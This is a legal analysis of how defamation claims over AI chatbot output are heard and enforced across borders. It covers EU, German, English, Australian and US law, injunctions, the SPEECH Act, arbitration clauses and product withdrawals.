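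In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's centre of interests is where it carries out most of its business, even if its registered office is elsewhere. According to IPPT's *CJEU on jurisdiction regarding online publications*, the court also held that a request to correct or remove a falsehood is "single and indivisible", so a claimant cannot make it in every country where people could read the page. Under the operative wording in the legal database InterLex, the company can seek correction, removal and compensation for all its damage in the country where its interests are centred, so the location of the victim's business matters more than the developer's address.

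This EU rule applies to defendants with a base in the EU. The published Munich judgment omits the defendant's name, so it does not show which Google company the publishers sued. German courts apply their own rules to a company based only in the United States. In the Campact case, LG Hamburg accepted jurisdiction because Grok's post was in German, replied to a German-language post, was aimed at German users and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the court did not rely on Grok's general availability in Germany. An answer in German about an accountant in Munich would probably meet this test, but an answer in English to a user in Texas might not.

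England has a stricter rule for defamation claims against foreign defendants. Under section 9 of the Defamation Act 2013, a court cannot hear the claim unless England and Wales is "clearly the most appropriate place" among all those where the defendant published the statement. Parliament wanted to stop libel tourism, in which foreigners sued in London over publications that few people there had read. Defendants in the EU used to be exempt, but since Brexit the test has applied to any defendant domiciled outside the UK (Inforrm, 2021).

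The test has kept out claimants with weak links to England. The Law Gazette reports that in *Wright v Ver* the Court of Appeal refused to allow a claim over social media posts by a US-born citizen of St Kitts and Nevis who lived in Japan. Ashby's *Permission To Serve Outside The Jurisdiction In Defamation Claims* describes a British man's 2024 attempt to sue Wikipedia's San Francisco-based operator over an article about his forgery conviction in Switzerland. The judge refused because the man had lived abroad for most of the past 27 years and the article had nothing to do with England. The man had also told the court that he lived in the UK, and he had sued too late. But Walter Soriano, a businessman living in London, met the test when he sued the American website Forensic News.

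The accountant in Leeds should meet the section 9 test easily. If the only known answer went to a business owner in Leeds, there is no other place to compare with England. The section also counts statements with "substantially the same" meaning, so answers to users abroad could matter, but few people outside Yorkshire have reason to ask about her. An internationally known politician would have more difficulty. The accountant would still normally need the court's permission to serve the claim in the United States, which means showing a real prospect of success and paying for an extra stage.

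Australia makes it easier to sue a foreign publisher. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), a Melbourne businessman sued an American publisher in Victoria over an article on its website. Dow Jones argued that publication occurred in New Jersey, where it had uploaded the article to its servers. The High Court of Australia held that defamation ordinarily occurs where a reader downloads the material and the claimant's reputation suffers. To stop the case, Dow Jones had to show that Victoria was a "clearly inappropriate" place to hear it, which is almost the reverse of the English test.

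Dow Jones warned that publishers would have to consider the law of every country from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe. The High Court replied that a publisher who knows whom it is writing about can nearly always tell which law that person will use. That was a good answer to a magazine that chose to write about a man in Melbourne, but it works less well for a chatbot. The developer may know roughly where the user is, but the person described in the answer may live elsewhere, and the model may have learned nothing about that person beyond a directory listing. A filter based only on the user's location could therefore apply the wrong country's policy.

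### Whose law applies

The EU has common rules on which court hears a defamation case but not on which law the court applies. Its Rome II Regulation determines the applicable law for most wrongs but excludes violations of personality rights, including defamation. Each member state therefore uses its own rule. German courts normally apply the law of the place where the defendant acted, but the injured person can insist on the law of the place where the harm occurred, so a developer cannot avoid German law for harm in Germany by moving its engineers or servers. In the Munich case, the publishers asked for German law and the court applied it.

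A developer headquartered in Dublin could still argue that Irish law limits what a Munich court can demand of it. In *eDate Advertising* (2011), the Court of Justice held that member states must generally not hold an online service from another member state to stricter requirements than its home country's law imposes. The argument would probably help little, because Irish libel law also makes the defendant prove that a damaging statement is true.

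English courts apply English law to statements read in England. For statements read abroad, an old common-law rule generally requires the claim to succeed under both English law and the law of the place of publication. If the accountant sued in London over answers that Americans had read, the developer could therefore rely on American protections for speech. The High Court of Australia took a similar view of publication in the United States. Gutnick avoided those protections by suing only over the damage to his reputation in Victoria, and the accountant could likewise limit her claim to answers read in England.

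The Australian judges also suggested that whether a publisher acted reasonably might one day depend partly on the rules of the place where it acted. An American developer could then argue that it had reasonably relied on a warning that a Georgia court accepted. But the judges did not decide the point, and Australian courts would have to develop the law considerably before this argument could succeed.

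### How far an injunction reaches

The Munich court refused Google's request to confine the injunction to Germany. It reasoned that the Brussels I Regulation gave it jurisdiction over a cross-border dispute and required other member states to recognise its judgment. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) also describes the order as effective across the area the regulation covers. The court's reasoning does not extend to what people see in New York, but the order states no territorial limit, so its effect outside the EU is unsettled.

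If Google removed the accusations only for users in Germany, someone in Vienna could type the same words and still read that Verlagshaus24 is known for dubious business practices, and the publishers could ask the Munich court to fine Google. To avoid that risk, a filter must cover at least the whole EU. A separate policy for Germany is therefore less useful, because one German complaint can force a change in every member state.

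The order covers fifteen statements about two companies and does not require better answers about anyone else. Google could comply by blocking both names across the EU.

Other European orders may apply outside Europe. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), which concerned insults against an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not stop national courts from ordering a host to remove content worldwide, within the limits of international law. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), it held that EU data protection law does not require a search engine to remove results worldwide. A developer that corrects its system's output only in Europe will often comply, but it needs to check where each order applies.

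### What an American court will enforce

Suppose the High Court in London awards the accountant £20,000 and the developer refuses to pay. She takes the judgment to a court in California, where the developer has its money. The US *Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act* (the SPEECH Act, 2010) bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the person who won it proves several things.

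She must first show either that English law protected speech at least as well as American law would have, or that an American court would also have found the developer liable. She cannot show the first, because English law presumes that the statement is false and does not require fault. To show the second, she must prove that the developer was negligent, which she did not have to prove in England. In *Trout Point Lodge v Handshoe* (2013), the owners of a Canadian hotel had won a libel judgment in Nova Scotia against a Mississippi blogger who had not defended the case. A federal appeals court refused to enforce it, partly because the owners had not shown that they would have won in Mississippi.

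The accountant must also prove that the English court's jurisdiction met American standards of due process. She can probably do this if the developer sells subscriptions in England. Finally, she must show that the judgment is consistent with Section 230. In an American libel case, the developer would have to take the risk of invoking that section itself, but here it could leave her to prove that the section does not cover generated text. She has the better argument, but the question is open, and she would be paying lawyers to settle it in order to recover £20,000. If she lost on any of these grounds, the court would normally order her to pay the developer's legal fees.

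Goldman (2010), in *New Anti-Libel Tourism Act (HR 2765) Extends 47 USC 230*, concluded that the SPEECH Act's requirements for enforcing foreign defamation judgments would in effect prevent claimants from searching the world for a friendlier court. The requirements apply in both state and federal courts, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *The SPEECH Act*, Congress probably meant them to override state laws on the subject. The Act also lets an American developer ask a federal court to declare a foreign defamation judgment unenforceable before the claimant tries to enforce it.

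Suing under a different law may not help her. The Act defines defamation to include any "similar claim" that speech is false or has caused emotional distress, so an American court might treat a judgment over inaccurate personal data as a defamation judgment. The Act covers only foreign defamation judgments, so a judgment for a physical injury that followed bad medical advice is more likely to fall outside it.

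The Act concerns final judgments, so it does not apply to the Munich publishers' interim order. The publishers would still have trouble enforcing the order in California, because American courts generally don't enforce foreign interim orders or collect foreign fines.

### A firm with European revenue and a firm with none

The SPEECH Act binds only American courts, so it does not stop a German court from fining an American company or seizing its assets in Germany. The High Court of Australia observed in *Gutnick* that the value of a judgment depends heavily on whether the claimant can enforce it where the defendant has assets.

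A hypothetical developer makes €100 million a year in profit from European subscribers and has bank accounts in Germany. It ignores an injunction like the one in Munich and repeats the falsehood 20 times. At the maximum fine of €250,000 per breach, it owes €5 million, which the German authorities can collect from those accounts. The developer could escape collection by withdrawing from Europe, but it would lose the €100 million a year. The SPEECH Act therefore makes almost no difference to this developer, which will block or correct the statement.

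A second developer offers the same model on a free website, with all its staff, servers and bank accounts in the United States. A German court could impose the same fines but would have nothing in Germany to seize. If the developer cares only about money, German libel law gives it hardly any reason to check the model's answers. The fines could still cause trouble later if the developer began to sell subscriptions in Europe or if a company with European assets wanted to buy it. A claimant might also seek an order against an app store or hosting company that does business in Germany.

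A developer that earns only €50,000 a year in Europe may withdraw, even if its model is at least as accurate as its larger competitor's, because one maximum fine would cost it five years of that revenue. A country can put pressure on a foreign developer only up to roughly the value of what the developer owns and hopes to earn there.

English judgments are also harder to enforce across the EU than German ones. Britain left the EU's system of mutual recognition, and the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which now applies between Britain and the EU, excludes defamation. If the developer keeps its European money in Dublin, the accountant in Leeds would have to ask an Irish court to enforce her judgment under Ireland's own rules.

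### Arbitration clauses and local subsidiaries

A developer can also use its terms of service to keep claims out of court. Jeffery Battle, who sued Microsoft for defamation in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (*Battle v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2024), had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003. Account holders had to accept an agreement that also covered Bing and Copilot. The agreement required arbitration of disputes and defined a dispute to be "as broad as it can be". Microsoft said Battle had accepted the latest version on 12 October 2023, three months after he sued. Battle, who represented himself, offered no evidence to the contrary.

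This clause can therefore bind people who never asked the chatbot anything, if they accepted the terms for another purpose. The version in Battle's case applied only to people living in the United States, so the accountant in Leeds could still go to court even if she had a Microsoft account.

Arbitration protects the developer partly by keeping disputes quiet. The Federalist Society's *When AI Defames* (2025) points out that arbitration made Battle's case less likely to set a precedent. Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, could not tell from the court's docket whether the arbitration had finished. Under Microsoft's terms, an arbitrator could order the company to do something for Battle but could not grant relief that would affect anyone else. The arbitration clause reduces Microsoft's legal risk without making Bing more accurate. It covers almost every kind of dispute, so it is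 not evidence that Microsoft was worried about libel in particular.

A local subsidiary protects a developer less from libel claims than from privacy enforcement. OpenAI's Dublin company helped it overturn the Italian fine because Ireland's data protection authority became its lead privacy regulator. Libel law has no equivalent rule. Under the Brussels I Regulation, a claimant in Munich can sue a Dublin company there, and the subsidiary may hold money that she can collect.

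A developer could still limit its exposure to English claims by keeping its subsidiary's role small. If a British subsidiary only sells subscriptions, the developer can argue that the American parent published the answer and that the accountant must meet the section 9 test. If the subsidiary runs the chatbot, she can sue it in England without meeting that test.

### Withholding a product and releasing the weights

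Developers have repeatedly kept AI products out of European countries, at least for a time.

| Product | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked users in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | Privacy regulator's order |
| Bard | Google left the EU out of a wide release in May 2023 and launched there in July | Irish regulator's privacy questions |
| Meta AI | Meta postponed its European launch in June 2024 and began it in March 2025 | Irish regulator's objections to training on users' posts |
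| Apple Intelligence | Apple announced a delay in the EU in June 2024 | Competition law |
| Llama models that process images | Meta withheld them from the EU in 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, reportedly over privacy |

These cases show that a company can withhold a product from Europe when it wants to. Libel was not the stated reason in any of them, so they don't show that strict libel law would make a company do so.

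One of the complaints in the Italian regulator's order was that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. Before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI offered people a way to have inaccurate data erased but said that it could not yet correct such data. It also extended the right to object to the use of personal data in training to everyone in Europe, including people who did not use ChatGPT. Pressure from one country led to new rights for people across Europe, but OpenAI did not promise more accurate answers.

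Google did not threaten to withdraw the Overviews from Germany when it responded to the Munich judgment. In a statement quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, it said only that it disagreed, would appeal and regarded the errors as "specific and narrow". Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio was more closely connected to libel, but it followed an American senator's complaint and was not a way of avoiding a strict foreign law.

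A developer that withdraws from a country may also still be sued there. If its chatbot is unavailable in Germany but tells a client in Zurich that the Munich accountant is a fraudster, the accountant still loses the client and may be able to sue in Munich.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers. This moves the risk to whoever offers the model to the public, because they look more like the publisher than the developer does. The Munich court held Google responsible partly because it offered the Overviews to users and controlled the algorithms, and a developer does neither when a stranger runs its model. An Australian claimant could argue that the developer still contributed to the publication, as the media companies in *Voller* had, but the link is weaker when a separate business chose the model, its instructions and its sources.

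Gemma shows the limits of this route. People could download it, but Google also offered it on its own website, and Starbuck is suing Google over some of Gemma's output. Developers usually say they release models openly to encourage wider use and research, so a lower libel risk is probably a side effect. Open release does little for accuracy either. A company in Leeds that runs an open model is easier for the accountant to sue than one in California, but it may have little money and less ability to test or retrain the model.

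### One standard for every country?

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford argued that companies often follow strict EU rules everywhere because it costs less than making different products for different markets. This effect works against regulatory arbitrage. It requires a large market, authorities able to enforce strict rules, a regulated activity that cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is impractical or expensive to divide by country.

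Libel in Germany meets most of these conditions fairly well. Few large developers want to give up European customers, the fines are substantial, and the victim's reputation remains in Munich wherever the developer moves. It is less clear whether the product is hard to divide.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's rules would probably change products sold elsewhere, especially the "high-risk" systems of large American companies. Their argument applies only partly to libel. The AI Act sets common requirements that a company can design for in advance. But people bring libel claims individually, and the EU has no common libel law, so it is unclear what European standard for truthfulness a developer could adopt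 worldwide.

How easily a developer can offer different versions of a product in different countries depends on what it changes. Training a model to admit that it knows nothing about an obscure accountant is expensive to do twice, so the developer would probably give the improved model to users everywhere. A name filter is easy to confine to one country, but it is so cheap that OpenAI seems to have applied its own across borders. A Brussels effect in libel law could therefore lead developers to extend refusals to other countries as readily as improvements in accuracy.

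Checking answers against sources falls between these cases. The developer can build the check once and switch it on by country, but each run costs money. The developer has little reason to switch it off outside Europe if it is cheap or if false answers also drive away American customers. Setting a separate policy for each market looks more attractive if the check is expensive and American courts accept a warning as a defence.

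Google's appeal in Munich could test whether a ruling in one country changes what a developer does in another. If Google loses and starts to check Overviews about German companies against their sources, it could use the same program to protect Wolf River Electric in Minnesota. The Munich order would not require Google to do so, so its decision would depend on what each check cost and what the Minnesota court decided.
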